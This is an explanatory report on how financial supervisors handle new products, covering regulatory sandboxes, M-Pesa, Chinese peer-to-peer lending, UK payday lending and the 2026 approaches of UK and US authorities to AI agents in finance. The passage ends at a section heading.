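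The best independent evidence is about funding. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studied how much money UK financial technology firms raised between 2014 and mid-2019, by which time the FCA had accepted 118 firms in five groups. Because the groups entered at different dates, the study could compare the change in funding among firms that had already entered with the change over the same period among firms that would enter later. It estimated that entry increased funding by about 15%, or roughly $700,000 per firm. A comparison with similar firms that never entered gave almost the same result.

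The effect was strongest in the first two quarters after entry, and after a year it was too small to distinguish from chance. Cornelli and colleagues concluded that investors treated entry as a certificate of quality. A test lasts about six months, so much of the extra money arrived before the firms had final results to show. Investors seem to have responded more to the FCA's choice of firms than to anything the tests found, which weakens the case that sandboxes reveal risk.

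The journal version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also found that firms that entered the sandbox were more likely to survive and filed more patents. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found evidence of benefits beyond the participants. None of these findings measures safety, since a firm can attract investors and survive for years while selling a harmful product. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that it was too early to judge the effects on customers or financial stability.

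International comparisons rely mostly on the opinions of the people who run sandboxes. The CGAP-World Bank *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey* (2019) received replies from half of the 62 financial regulators contacted. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) covers 73 sandboxes in 57 countries and draws on case studies and interviews. Tests lasted from two weeks to two years. Policymakers reported mixed results for competition, and there was little evidence that sandboxes designed to reach people without bank accounts did so better than general ones. In countries with few technology firms, hardly anyone applied, and the cost to the supervisor may have exceeded the benefit.

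The World Bank found that sandboxes helped some authorities write better rules. But some of the policymakers it interviewed attributed this to open discussion with firms, which a supervisor can have without running a trial.

### Who gets in

Even if a sandbox recorded every harm to customers, its harm rate would be hard to apply to the whole market, because the FCA selected firms that looked well prepared and beneficial to customers. Suppose all the firms in a new business have the same number of customers. A third of the firms are careful and harm one customer in 5,000, while the rest harm one in 500. If only the careful firms enter the sandbox, the supervisor will see a rate of one in 5,000, but the rate across the market will be one in 714, which is seven times as high.

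Cornelli and colleagues compared early entrants with later ones, which helps to show what the sandbox did for the firms that got in. The comparison does not solve this problem, because it does not show how dangerous the product would be if firms that didn't get in offered it.

The entry requirements also excluded some of the activities that supervisors most need to understand. Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance or run a trading venue often couldn't meet the capital and other requirements, even for a small test. The customers who join a test may also differ from typical customers. The FCA recognised in its original plan that cautious people might refuse to join a trial that required their consent, which would distort the results.

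### What a small trial can miss

Suppose a product seriously harms one customer in 5,000, and a firm tests it on 1,000 people. The chance that the trial harms nobody is (1 − 1/5,000)^1,000, or 82%. If the firm then launches the product to two million customers, it will harm about 400 of them. The chance of a trial with no harm depends on its size and on how common the harm is:

| Customers in the trial | Harm to 1 in 100 | Harm to 1 in 1,000 | Harm to 1 in 5,000 |
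|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 98% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 37% | 82% |
| 5,000 | Under 0.01% | 0.7% | 37% |
| 15,000 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 5% |

A trial of 1,000 people is therefore very likely to reveal common faults but likely to miss rare ones. The table also assumes that somebody notices every case. If only one harmed customer in ten complains before the trial ends, the chance of no complaints about the one-in-5,000 harm rises from 82% to 98%.

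Some harms already happen with existing products, so the supervisor has to detect an increase. Suppose 1% of customers normally complain, and the new product raises this to 1.5%. A trial of 1,000 customers would then produce about 15 complaints instead of 10. But an ordinary product would produce 15 or more about 8% of the time, so the result would be weak evidence of harm. With 10,000 customers, there would be about 150 complaints instead of 100, a difference that would almost never be due to chance.

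Adding customers to a sandbox trial doesn't help reveal harm that takes longer to appear than the trial lasts. A six-month trial of a loan product, for example, would end before any borrower defaulted in the second year.

Sandboxes also don't help if the harm appears only when a large share of the market uses the product. Suppose a bank holds £10 billion from a million savers with £10,000 each, and 1,000 of them try an AI agent that moves savings to whichever bank pays the most interest. If all 1,000 leave on the same day, the bank loses £10 million, or 0.1% of its deposits. The trial looks like a success because the savers earn more. If 300,000 savers use similar agents, £3 billion could leave in a day, which may be more than the bank can pay at short notice.

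Sheldon Mills, who led a review for the FCA, described a milder version of this possibility in *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026). He thought that agents acting for enough customers could move money continuously and so change the prices and products that banks offer. He also warned that firms relying on similar models might behave alike. The FCA kept its tests small so that they could not endanger the financial system, but tests that small are badly suited to studying either problem.

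A supervisor can reduce this difficulty by raising the limit in steps and checking the results at each one, or by watching a full launch closely, as Kenya's central bank did with the mobile payment service M-Pesa. Both approaches give better information about the effects of size, but they put more people at risk while the supervisor is still learning.

### An underused trial and a useful one

The EU's pilot for trading securities on blockchains attracted too few firms to be a useful trial. It opened in March 2023 and let trading and settlement platforms apply for exemptions from some of the usual rules. In return, a platform could admit shares only of companies worth less than €500 million, and the total value of its securities generally had to stay below €6 billion. By mid-2025 only three platforms had permission, and there was very little trading.

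The limits were probably one reason there was so little trading, since a firm had to pay for a complete platform but could earn only a small platform's income. Another was the lack of a widely accepted way to pay with central bank money on a blockchain. With so little trading, the pilot could not reveal much about how these markets behave under stress. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the limits considerably.

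The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that enforces consumer finance law, got more information from a single firm. Upstart, an online lender, used software that considered applicants' education and jobs as well as their credit records. The software might help people with short credit histories, but it could also discriminate, because education and work are related to race. In September 2017 the bureau sent Upstart a no-action letter, saying that the bureau's staff did not intend to act against the company under the main law on lending discrimination. In return, Upstart agreed to test its model regularly and share the results.

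Upstart compared its model with a more traditional one, and the bureau published the findings in 2019. The new model approved 27% more applicants, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. For example, if the older model approved 100 people at an average rate of 20%, the new one would approve 127 at about 16.8%. Approvals rose in every racial and ethnic group that Upstart tested, and for both men and women.

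This evidence was useful because it answered a specific question with a stated comparison. But it came from the company, and it did not show that the model treated everyone equally, because approvals can rise for every group while large gaps between groups remain. A law firm that later monitored Upstart, under an agreement with two advocacy groups, found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white applicants.

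The results also came from years of low unemployment, so they could not show how the loans would perform in a recession. And the arrangement depended on the model staying much the same. In 2022 Upstart asked the bureau to end the letter early so that it could add many new variables without waiting for the bureau to review them, and the bureau agreed.

### Trials of AI

The FCA now runs a similar scheme for AI, called AI Live Testing. It planned two groups of roughly five to ten firms (FCA, 2025). Seven firms, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, joined the first group and began work with the FCA in October 2025. Eight firms, including Barclays, UBS and the payments company GoCardless, joined the second and started testing in April 2026 (FCA, 2026). The second group's projects range from detecting money laundering to payments made by AI agents. Advai, a London company, helps with the technical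 side of the scheme.

The selection problem is at least as large as in the original sandbox. The FCA's *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026) invited firms with mature products they were about to launch. Such firms have usually fixed the obvious faults already, and large banks have more staff to look for them than small companies do.

The second group's tests run until the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. As of December 2026, there are no full results. In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice drawn partly from the live tests and partly from ordinary supervision. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the examples cover topics such as checking results for different groups of customers, deciding who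 is responsible and preparing for breakdowns. They are helpful to firms, but they don't include a count of how often the systems failed.

Ordinary supervision may be finding more problems than the trials because it reaches more firms. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported that lawyers had warned about failings the FCA detected at more than 200 companies. EconoTimes reported that an FCA official also wants firms to include serious AI failures and near misses in their reports of major incidents. Near misses would be especially valuable because they provide some of the missing history without the losses.

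Hong Kong's central bank, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, started a sandbox for generative AI in 2024 with Cyberport, a government-owned technology park. Banks get computing power and feedback from supervisors while they test uses such as fraud detection and customer service. The first group had 10 banks with 15 projects, and the second, announced in October 2025, had 20 banks with 27 projects. Several of the newer projects use one AI system to check another's work. The authority has shared practical lessons from the trials, including ways to reduce made-up answers, but these are mostly advice, not a comparable record of failures.

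Rare faults are easier to find in an AI system than in most financial products, because a firm can quickly test the system on thousands of invented customer requests without putting any customer at risk. A test of 15,000 requests has a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one request in 5,000. This works only if the invented requests resemble real ones, and it can't show how other firms' agents would react.

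Sandbox trials also have the disadvantage that the product may change soon afterwards. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models, the most capable kind, between late 2025 and July 2026. If a bank tests an agent for six months and its supplier then replaces the underlying model, the bank doesn't know whether the error rate it measured still applies. It can repeat the automated tests quickly, but a new trial with customers would take months.

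The EU plans the widest use of sandboxes. Its AI Act requires every member state to have at least one for AI systems, alone or jointly with other states. The deadline was 2 August 2026, but legislators have postponed it to 2 August 2027. Spain started early, choosing 12 systems for a pilot in 2025, and later published guides on how to comply with the Act.

A firm that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not face fines under the Act for what happens in the sandbox, though it remains liable for any damage it causes to others. That gives firms less reason to hide faults from the supervisor. The Act also requires national authorities to write annual reports on their sandboxes, covering incidents as well as good practice, and to publish the reports or summaries of them. The first report is due a year after a sandbox opens, so most countries will probably not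 publish one until 2027 or 2028.

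## When did waiting work, and when did it fail?

A supervisor can also wait instead of running a trial or requiring approval. Waiting has a poor reputation in finance, partly because Congress left most swaps unregulated in 2000 and the Federal Reserve barely used its mortgage powers until 2008. British MPs now accuse the Bank of England of waiting too long on AI. But waiting can also work, as it did for Kenya's central bank with mobile payments.

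### The case for waiting

A rule written before anyone has used a product rests on guesses about who will use it and how it will fail. If the guesses are wrong, the rule may block something useful or guard against the wrong danger. A year of real use replaces some of those guesses with facts. Waiting for those facts before deciding has what economists call option value, which is larger when the decision is hard to reverse.

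Financial rules are often hard to reverse, according to Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014). Romano, a law professor at Yale, was writing about laws passed during financial crises, when legislators know little about what went wrong and feel great pressure to act. They tend to adopt proposals that somebody had already drafted for a different problem. Congress then took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from one audit requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on company accounts. It took decades to repeal the Depression-era separation of commercial and investment banking. (A long life doesn't prove that a rule is bad, and that separation still has defenders.)

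Romano also doubted that firms' knowledge could make up for what supervisors didn't know. Basel II relied on banks' internal estimates of risk, and the banks were wrong too.

### The case against

Products are also hard to reverse once they are widespread. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) calls this the "dilemma of control". "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," Collingridge wrote (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018), and by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. In 1908, for example, it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution.

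*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes much of the difficulty to the groups that form around a technology and want it to continue. In finance, trying to close a product that holds millions of people's savings can also start the run that the supervisor feared.

Collingridge wanted decision-makers to favour technologies they could still change after people had come to rely on them. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

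The two arguments therefore differ on whether a bad rule or a bad product is harder to undo. There is no general answer, but an authority can make either easier to undo by putting an expiry date on the rule or limiting how large the product gets while evidence comes in.

### Rules that expire

Romano proposed that a law passed in a crisis, and the detailed rules made under it, should expire on a set date unless legislators renewed them. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018) explains that the deadline would come with an automatic review of how the rules had worked. Romano also wanted supervisors to have the power to waive rules and to try out alternatives on a small scale. Romano and Levin later drew on evolutionary biology to restate the case in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy*, arguing that markets keep changing while laws made in a crisis tend to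 stay as they are.

The legal scholar John Coffee objected that a crisis is often the only time when legislators can overcome the industry's lobbyists. Putting an expiry date on a rule gives the lobbyists a second chance after the public has lost interest. The date may also fall in a boom, when the lack of recent losses makes the rule look unnecessary.

An authority could also set an expiry date on a decision to wait. The exclusion of swaps had no such date. If it had been due to lapse in 2005 unless renewed, someone might have had to find out how much protection AIG had sold. Congress would probably have renewed it anyway, because there had been so few losses by then. A review is only as good as the figures collected in the meantime. Two launches in 2007 differed greatly in the figures that were collected.

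### M-Pesa and the letter of no objection

M-Pesa lets people in Kenya send money by mobile phone. In 2006 only 19% of the population had a bank account, and most people who sent money home gave it to a friend or a bus company to carry. Safaricom, the country's largest phone company, approached the Central Bank of Kenya about the service in August of that year.

The central bank had no clear power over payment services run by firms that weren't banks. According to the Alliance for Financial Inclusion's *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010), the central bank spent six months examining whether M-Pesa was legally a bank, whether criminals could launder money through it, and whether the technology would work. Its lawyers concluded that M-Pesa was not a bank, mainly because Safaricom would not lend out customers' money or pay interest on it. The consultancy that had developed the system also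 tested it.

In February 2007 the central bank sent a short letter of no objection, allowing the launch on certain conditions. Safaricom had to protect customers against fraud and loss, guard against money laundering, keep records for the authorities, and obey existing law. The service opened in March.

The most important safeguard was a trust account at a commercial bank. When a customer hands an agent 1,000 shillings in cash, the agent sends the customer 1,000 shillings of electronic money that the agent has already paid for. The trust account holds an equal sum, which Safaricom can't use in its business. If every customer wanted cash on the same day, agents might run short of notes, but the trust account would still hold enough to repay everyone. The trust did not protect customers if the bank holding the account failed.

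Safaricom also limited each transfer to 35,000 shillings (about $450) and sent monthly figures to the central bank. The first set, in June 2007, showed 175,000 customers and 577 agents. The company asked for approval before each expansion, such as letting employers pay salaries through the system.

By late 2008 M-Pesa had more than four million customers, and banks were complaining that it was doing their work without a license. The finance minister ordered an audit, saying, "I don't know whether M-Pesa will end up well." The central bank could answer with nearly two years of records. In 2008 M-Pesa had moved 167 billion shillings, less than 1% of the value that passed through the country's main system for large payments. In a survey of about 3,000 users, more than 80% were happy with the service. The audit also found gaps. Because some customers were using M-Pesa to store money, the central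 bank began to track how long balances stayed in accounts. It also asked for figures on complaints.

The Alliance for Financial Inclusion is a network of central banks and wrote its account with the Kenyan central bank's help, so the account may be generous, but the growth is not in doubt. CGAP, a research group based at the World Bank, counted 9.5 million customers after three years, in a country with 8.4 million bank accounts. *Enabling Mobile Money Policies in Kenya* (di Castri, Gidvani and Muthiora, 2014) reported that by March 2014 Kenyans were moving 192.6 billion shillings a month by phone, more than M-Pesa had handled in all of 2008. By 2024 the limit on a single transfer was 250,000 shillings (Safaricom, *AML/CFT/CPF Position Statement*, 2024), about seven times the original limit. Prices had risen much less.

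Kenya's parliament did not pass a law on payment systems until 2011. If the central bank had insisted on having the law first, Kenyans would have gone without M-Pesa for at least four years.

### Peer-to-peer lending in China

A peer-to-peer lending platform is a website that matches people who want to lend money with people who want to borrow it. China's boom and bust in this business ran from 2007 to 2020, according to *Why did the Peer-to-peer Lending Market Fail in China?* (Gu, Gui and Huang, 2021). For the first eight years, the business had no specific rules and no national authority in charge of it.

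China's peer-to-peer lending platforms were supposed only to introduce lenders to borrowers, but many pooled lenders' money or promised to cover losses, which made them resemble banks without capital. At their peak, they numbered about 5,000 by one official's count and 6,000 by another's. Huang notes in *Why Did the Peer-to-Peer Lending Market Fail in China?* that from 2013 to 2018 they arranged more lending than the rest of the world's platforms combined.

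Ezubao opened in 2014 and offered returns of up to about 15% a year. It paid earlier investors with money from new ones, and a former manager told state media that about 95% of the projects it listed were fake. It collapsed around the end of 2015. About 900,000 investors lost more than $8 billion, according to FinTech Futures' *China culls almost 6,000 P2P lenders in industry crackdown*.

In July 2015 the Chinese government made the banking regulator the supervisor of peer-to-peer lending. Detailed rules issued in August 2016 barred platforms from pooling money or guaranteeing returns, and required them to keep customers' funds at a bank. Kenya had put similar protections in place before launch, but in China thousands of firms already depended on operating without them. Outstanding loans roughly tripled after 2015, to 1.3 trillion yuan in June 2018. By November 2019 they had fallen to 540.8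 billion yuan, and 456 platforms were left (Han, *China's Scandal-Ridden P2P Sector Continues Shrinking*, 2019). A year later no platforms were left (Xinhua, *China's P2P platform number falls to zero*, 2020).

In August 2020 the platforms still owed investors more than 800 billion yuan ($115 billion), according to Chen, Leng and Woo of Reuters. By the following February police had recovered just over 80 billion yuan in assets, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021). The crackdown itself probably caused some of the losses, because borrowers who expected a platform to close had a reason to stop repaying. This is the difficulty Collingridge described, here affecting a whole national industry.

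### Why the results differed

The Kenyan central bank had monthly figures almost from the start, while in China the best-known figures came from a private website that tracked the industry. In Kenya a trust held customers' money, whereas Ezubao could spend what it received. Kenyan officials had one large company to watch, which had a brand to protect and a multinational shareholder, Vodafone. They met it regularly and decided on each expansion, even though nobody had tested their legal powers.

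The comparison is somewhat unfair, because moving money is safer than lending it. M-Pesa could keep every shilling in the bank, but a lending platform has to lend the money to borrowers, some of whom won't repay. Good records and a trust account would have made Ezubao's fraud much harder but would not have made the loans safe.

Kenya's central bank handled M-Pesa well, but it could do little about the lending apps that spread there in the 2010s. Many of the apps were run by firms that it did not supervise and had no figures on. Borrowers complained of very high charges and harassment, but Parliament did not give the central bank power over these lenders until December 2021.

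### A small model of waiting

Suppose a new product has a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is safe, its yearly benefit is 10 times its size. If it is harmful, the yearly harm is 20 times the square of its size. The expected value of allowing it at size s is:

0.8 × 10s − 0.2 × 20s² = 8s − 4s²

The last column of the table shows the result if harm is simply 20 times the size:

| Size | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net value | Net value if harm is proportional |
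|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | +4 | +4 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 0 | +8 |
| 4 | 32 | 64 | −32 | +16 |

The product is worth allowing at size 1 but disastrous at size 4, even though it is equally likely to be harmful at both sizes. Harm grows faster than use when each new user increases the danger to existing users, as when many savers or traders might all leave at once. The supervisor should then let the product start but cap its size. This is better than a ban, which is worth 0, or free growth.

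The cap is worth more if the first year shows more about whether the product is harmful. Suppose a year at size 1 settles the question for certain, and the supervisor then either stops the product or lets it grow to size 4. The first year is worth 4 and the second is worth 0.8 × 40, or 32, for a total of 36. If the product starts at size 4 instead, the first year is worth −32 and the second 32, for a total of 0.

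A year at a small size may not reveal the harm, however. If it reveals harm in only 60% of the cases where the product is harmful, there is an 8% chance that the product is harmful and nobody has noticed. In the second year, growing to size 4 is then worth 32 − 0.08 × 320 = 6.4, the same as staying at size 1 (8 − 0.08 × 20 = 6.4). If the first year would reveal harm less than 60% of the time, the supervisor does better to keep the cap than to jump to size 4.

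If harm grows only in proportion to use, the case for a cap depends on how hard the product will be to stop once it is large. Each unit of size adds the same expected gain, so a cap mostly wastes benefits if the supervisor can still stop a large product that proves harmful. Starting at size 4 is then worth 16 in the first year and 32 in the second, for a total of 48, compared with 36 for starting small. If the supervisor can't stop it, the second year at size 4 is worth only 16 and the total falls to 32, so starting small is slightly better again.

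The 20% chance of harm is invented, and a real supervisor would not know the true figure. If harm grows with the square of size, the product stops being worthwhile at a size of 4.5 when the chance of harm is 10%, but at only 0.75 when the chance is 40%. A supervisor therefore can't use the model to decide where to set the cap. The model does show that how harm grows with size matters as much as how likely it is, and supervisors can often make a reasonable judgement about that growth before launch.

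### Payday lending in Britain

A payday loan is a small loan due to be repaid from the borrower's next wages. British lenders typically charged about £25 to borrow £100 for 30 days. Many let borrowers who couldn't repay roll the loan over, which meant paying the charge and owing the £100, plus a new charge, a month later. After four rollovers, a borrower would have paid or owed £125 in charges and still owe the original £100.

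The Office of Fair Trading (OFT), which licensed consumer lenders, concluded in its *Review of high-cost credit* (2010), partly because few customers complained, that these markets worked "reasonably well" in some respects. It rejected a price cap, fearing that lenders would turn away people who had no other way to borrow. The review also recommended that the OFT collect figures on lending, prices, repeat business and defaults.

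That would have been a sensible way to wait, but two and a half years later the OFT still did not know how much each firm lent, according to the National Audit Office's *Regulating consumer credit* (2012). Tiny lenders and large banks paid the same licence fee, so the OFT's budget did not grow with the market. The OFT generally acted after receiving evidence of a problem, and it had never imposed a fine under the main consumer credit law. In 2013 a UK parliamentary committee criticised it for relying on complaints instead of looking for risks.

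Payday lending had meanwhile grown from about £900 million in 2008/09 to at least £2 billion in 2011/12. The Office of Fair Trading's *Payday Loans* (2013) finally provided detailed figures. Borrowers repaid 18% of loans late and never repaid another 14%. Lenders got about half their revenue from the 28% of loans that borrowers rolled over or refinanced. The share of one debt charity's clients who had payday loans rose from 3.7% in 2009 to 17% in 2012. The low number of complaints in 2010 had been weak evidence, since a borrower who keeps rolling over a loan may be in serious trouble without complaining.

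In December 2013 Parliament told the FCA, which was about to take over from the OFT, to cap the price of these loans. The FCA used its legal powers to obtain data on 16 million loans and the credit records of 4.6 million people. The FCA's *Proposals for a price cap on high-cost short-term credit* (2014) reported that, after a short initial period, people who only just qualified for a loan were worse off than people who were narrowly refused one. The OFT lacked this evidence in 2010, when it assumed that losing access to the loans would hurt borrowers.

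Since January 2015, lenders have been allowed to charge at most 0.8% a day, plus £15 for missed payments, and total charges cannot exceed the amount borrowed. The FCA's *High-cost credit* (2017) found that the typical cost of a loan had fallen from over £100 to about £60, saving 760,000 borrowers about £150 million a year. Defaults had also fallen, and there was no robust evidence that rejected applicants were turning to illegal lenders. Of those applicants, 63% thought being rejected was for the best.

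The FCA was judging its own work, and it did not separate the effect of the cap from that of its other new rules. Lending had also shrunk sharply in 2014, before the cap began. And borrowers were still more likely to get into trouble with other debts than their credit histories predicted. Still, the better results have lasted long enough that most opposition to the cap has faded. When the FCA consulted again in 2026, it found broad support for keeping the cap, according to its *High-cost short-term credit*. In September it dropped a planned second stage of data analysis and decided to monitor the market instead.

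The conditions that helped in Kenya were mostly missing in Britain:

| | M-Pesa | Chinese peer-to-peer lending | UK payday lending before 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early data | Monthly figures from the operator | Mostly from a private website | No regular figures on each firm's lending |
| Protection for customers | Money held in trust | Often none | No limit on charges or rollovers |
| Firms to watch | One | Thousands | Many, but three had 55% of the market |
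| Authority ready to act | Yes, though its powers were untested | None named until 2015 | Had powers but seldom used them |

Payday lending also fits the part of the model in which harm grows in proportion to use. One borrower's debts do little harm to other borrowers, so a limit on the size of the market would mostly have kept out people whom the loans helped. For a single borrower, though, harm can grow faster than use, because a fifth rollover is probably worse than the first. The FCA addresses this directly by capping total charges and allowing no more than two rollovers.

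The FCA was less successful with buy-now-pay-later credit, which lets shoppers split a bill into interest-free instalments, than with payday loans. The law exempted most of this lending from supervision. It grew from £60 million in 2017 to over £13 billion in 2024, according to the FCA's *Regulation of Deferred Payment Credit (unregulated Buy Now Pay Later)* (2026). A review for the FCA recommended rules in February 2021, when yearly lending was about £2.7 billion, but the final rules took another five years, according to A&O Shearman's *Buy Now, Pay Later* (2026). The rules, which require lenders to check that customers can afford to repay, took effect on 15 July 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how many borrowers the delay harmed.

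## How are supervisors treating AI agents in 2026?

US bank supervisors have so far not issued guidance for AI agents. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money because a model is wrong or misused. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), also known as SR 26-2, covers statistical models and simpler kinds of AI. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI, the agencies' term for AI agents, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". By contrast, the OCC issued guidance on credit derivatives in 1996 even though it called them new and largely untested.

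Several practices the agencies recommend for ordinary models would also suit agents. Under their guidance, a bank normally tests a model before using it. If the bank can't wait for testing, it limits the model's use or monitors it more closely. It compares the model's predictions with what happened, and gives independent experts enough standing to force changes. It also looks for shared data or assumptions that could make several models fail together.

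Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to predict whether an applicant will default, and an AI agent to gather the documents, run the model and make the offer. The guidance covers the model but not the agent, although an error by either can lead to a bad loan.

There is a reasonable case for leaving agents out of the guidance. The agencies define a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates. If a model predicts that 3% of borrowers will default, the bank can count the defaults later. An agent takes a series of actions, often with no single number to check, and its supplier may change the underlying model between tests. Applying guidance written for models that predict defaults might therefore create a lot of paperwork without telling banks much about what their agents will do.

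The agencies still expect banks to control their agents, but leave each bank to decide how through its own risk management and governance. Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not binding, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. US supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law, so they can stop a dangerous agent, but banks have no common description of good control. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Such a request collects opinions and evidence before supervisors decide whether to propose anything, so banks could be running agents for a long time before they know what examiners expect.

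In the meantime, supervisors have been asking banks directly about advanced AI. In *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported for Reuters in October that three leading US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The account relies on unnamed sources. The questions are sensible, but supervisors generally keep individual banks' answers confidential, so they do little to help other banks.

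### The British argument over waiting

Parliament's Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance, which the Bank denies. The committee wanted the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests designed around AI, and the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of 2026. Designation would let financial supervisors oversee the services those companies provide to banks. The committee could not see why the Treasury had been so slow to use this power, which it had held for more than a year.

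The Bank's deputy governor for financial stability replied on 1 April. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) argued that existing rules already apply to AI because they concern results, whatever technology a firm uses. The model risk principles that UK banks have had since 2023 were deliberately written to include factors relevant to AI. The Bank had also surveyed firms, held roundtables with them and set up a forum on AI with the FCA. Its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole system, judged in April that firms' use of generative or agentic AI did not yet endanger the system, though the risks could grow rapidly.

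Breeden noted that when the Bank and the FCA asked for views in 2022, many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to adopting AI safely and responsibly. Their answers show that they did not think the rules were stopping them from using AI, but not that the rules would protect anyone if an AI system went wrong.

Responding to the committee's requests, Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable. The Bank was studying possible AI scenarios and adding AI to its tests of cyber attacks and breakdowns, but the letter did not commit it to a separate AI stress test. The Treasury had not yet designated any AI or cloud companies and was still gathering evidence.

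Most of this is the kind of waiting that Kenya's central bank did with M-Pesa, and how well it works depends on the information supervisors receive. The Kenyans had monthly figures, while the Bank of England runs its main survey of AI use every two years. In a speech on 30 June, Breeden said that the length of software task the latest models could complete had been doubling about every four months in 2024. At that rate, it would double six times between surveys, a 64-fold increase. The Bank talks to firms between surveys, but those conversations don't give it figures it can compare from year to year.

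In the same speech Breeden sounded less satisfied with the existing rules, saying that they "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Advances in AI that spring had surprised the Bank. Payments are particularly difficult. If a customer tells an agent to keep the fridge full, it is unclear how the customer should authorise dozens of separate purchases, or who should bear the loss when the agent buys the wrong thing or pays a fraudster. The Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should treat agents. This is consistent with the April letter, in which Breeden had promised to keep the rules under review, but the emphasis had changed a good deal in three months.

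A week or so later, the review that Sheldon Mills led for the FCA reached a more reassuring conclusion about retail finance, finding that the overall framework "remains sound". The two parts that matter most for agents are the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives answerable for what their firms do. Neither mentions a particular technology, so both still apply when a firm replaces a clerk with an agent. Those who responded to the review wanted the rules explained more clearly rather than changed, and no firm argued for changing the way senior managers are held to account. However, firms would have to pay for new rules, so their support for the existing ones is not strong evidence that those rules are enough.

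Mills expected accountability to become harder to trace. The review describes five roles for a person working with an AI system, each leaving more to the AI: using it as a tool, planning with it, deciding on its recommendations, approving actions it has prepared, and only monitoring an agent that acts continuously within agreed limits. It is harder for an executive to answer for an agent that makes 40,000 decisions in a day, using a model that an outside supplier updated the week before, than for a single decision that an employee approved.

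Breeden and Mills disagree less than their best-known phrases suggest, because Mills also thought the most significant change would be to the whole system, where reliance on similar models could produce herding and common points of failure. Suppose a responsible executive at each of 20 banks has tested that bank's agent properly. All 20 agents could still sell the same bonds on the same morning, and none of the executives is responsible for the combined sales. Existing rules make clear who is responsible for a badly controlled agent, but they don't give anyone an equally clear duty to monitor what all the agents are doing together.

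Mills proposed that the FCA itself use AI to find patterns that no single firm can see. The FCA has adopted this idea, at least in outline. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reported in the autumn that the FCA intends to become an "agentic regulator", automating more of its supervision so that it can intervene sooner.

### What the FCA expects of firms that use agents

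The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in late November, is addressed to technology companies and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions, rather than only give information. A company whose agent does these things may need the FCA's authorisation, even if it calls itself a technology provider.

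This is pre-approval of the firm and its activities, not of each agent. Suppose a firm launches an app that compares savings accounts, then later lets it move customers' money to the best one. The new version may well need permission, even though the original may not have. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that firms must therefore reassess their products as they add abilities. The weakness is that the firm has to notice when a product starts to need permission, which can happen overnight through a software update.

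Many customers don't know when they are using a service outside the boundary. In the Mills Review's research, about 26% of consumers trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, but few realised that the formal routes to compensation would not apply. Parliament sets the boundary, so the FCA can't move it.

Authorised firms stay responsible for their agents, even when another company built them. Albu reports that the FCA expects these firms to show that they understand how much autonomy an agent has, what risks it creates, and what controls would work in real time and under stress. They must also prepare for agents that belong to their customers. A bank should be able to tell when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has allowed the agent to do, and how the customer can get help. The FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payments ordered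 by agents at all. That leaves each bank with a hard decision, and until the law on liability is clearer, two banks may treat the same mistaken payment differently.

The FCA's guidance describes several ways consumers can give an agent authority, according to Business Quarter. They can, for example, approve each transaction or let the agent act within limits set beforehand. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) also reports the FCA's view that agents need clear limits.

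A spending limit works without any estimate of how often agents fail. If a customer caps an agent at £500 a month and the cap holds, a faulty agent can waste at most £500 of that customer's money each month. But if a million customers use the same agent with the same cap, one fault could cost them £500 million in total. A spending cap also does not prevent a bank run if the agents are moving savings.

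### Halts, simulations and recovery plans

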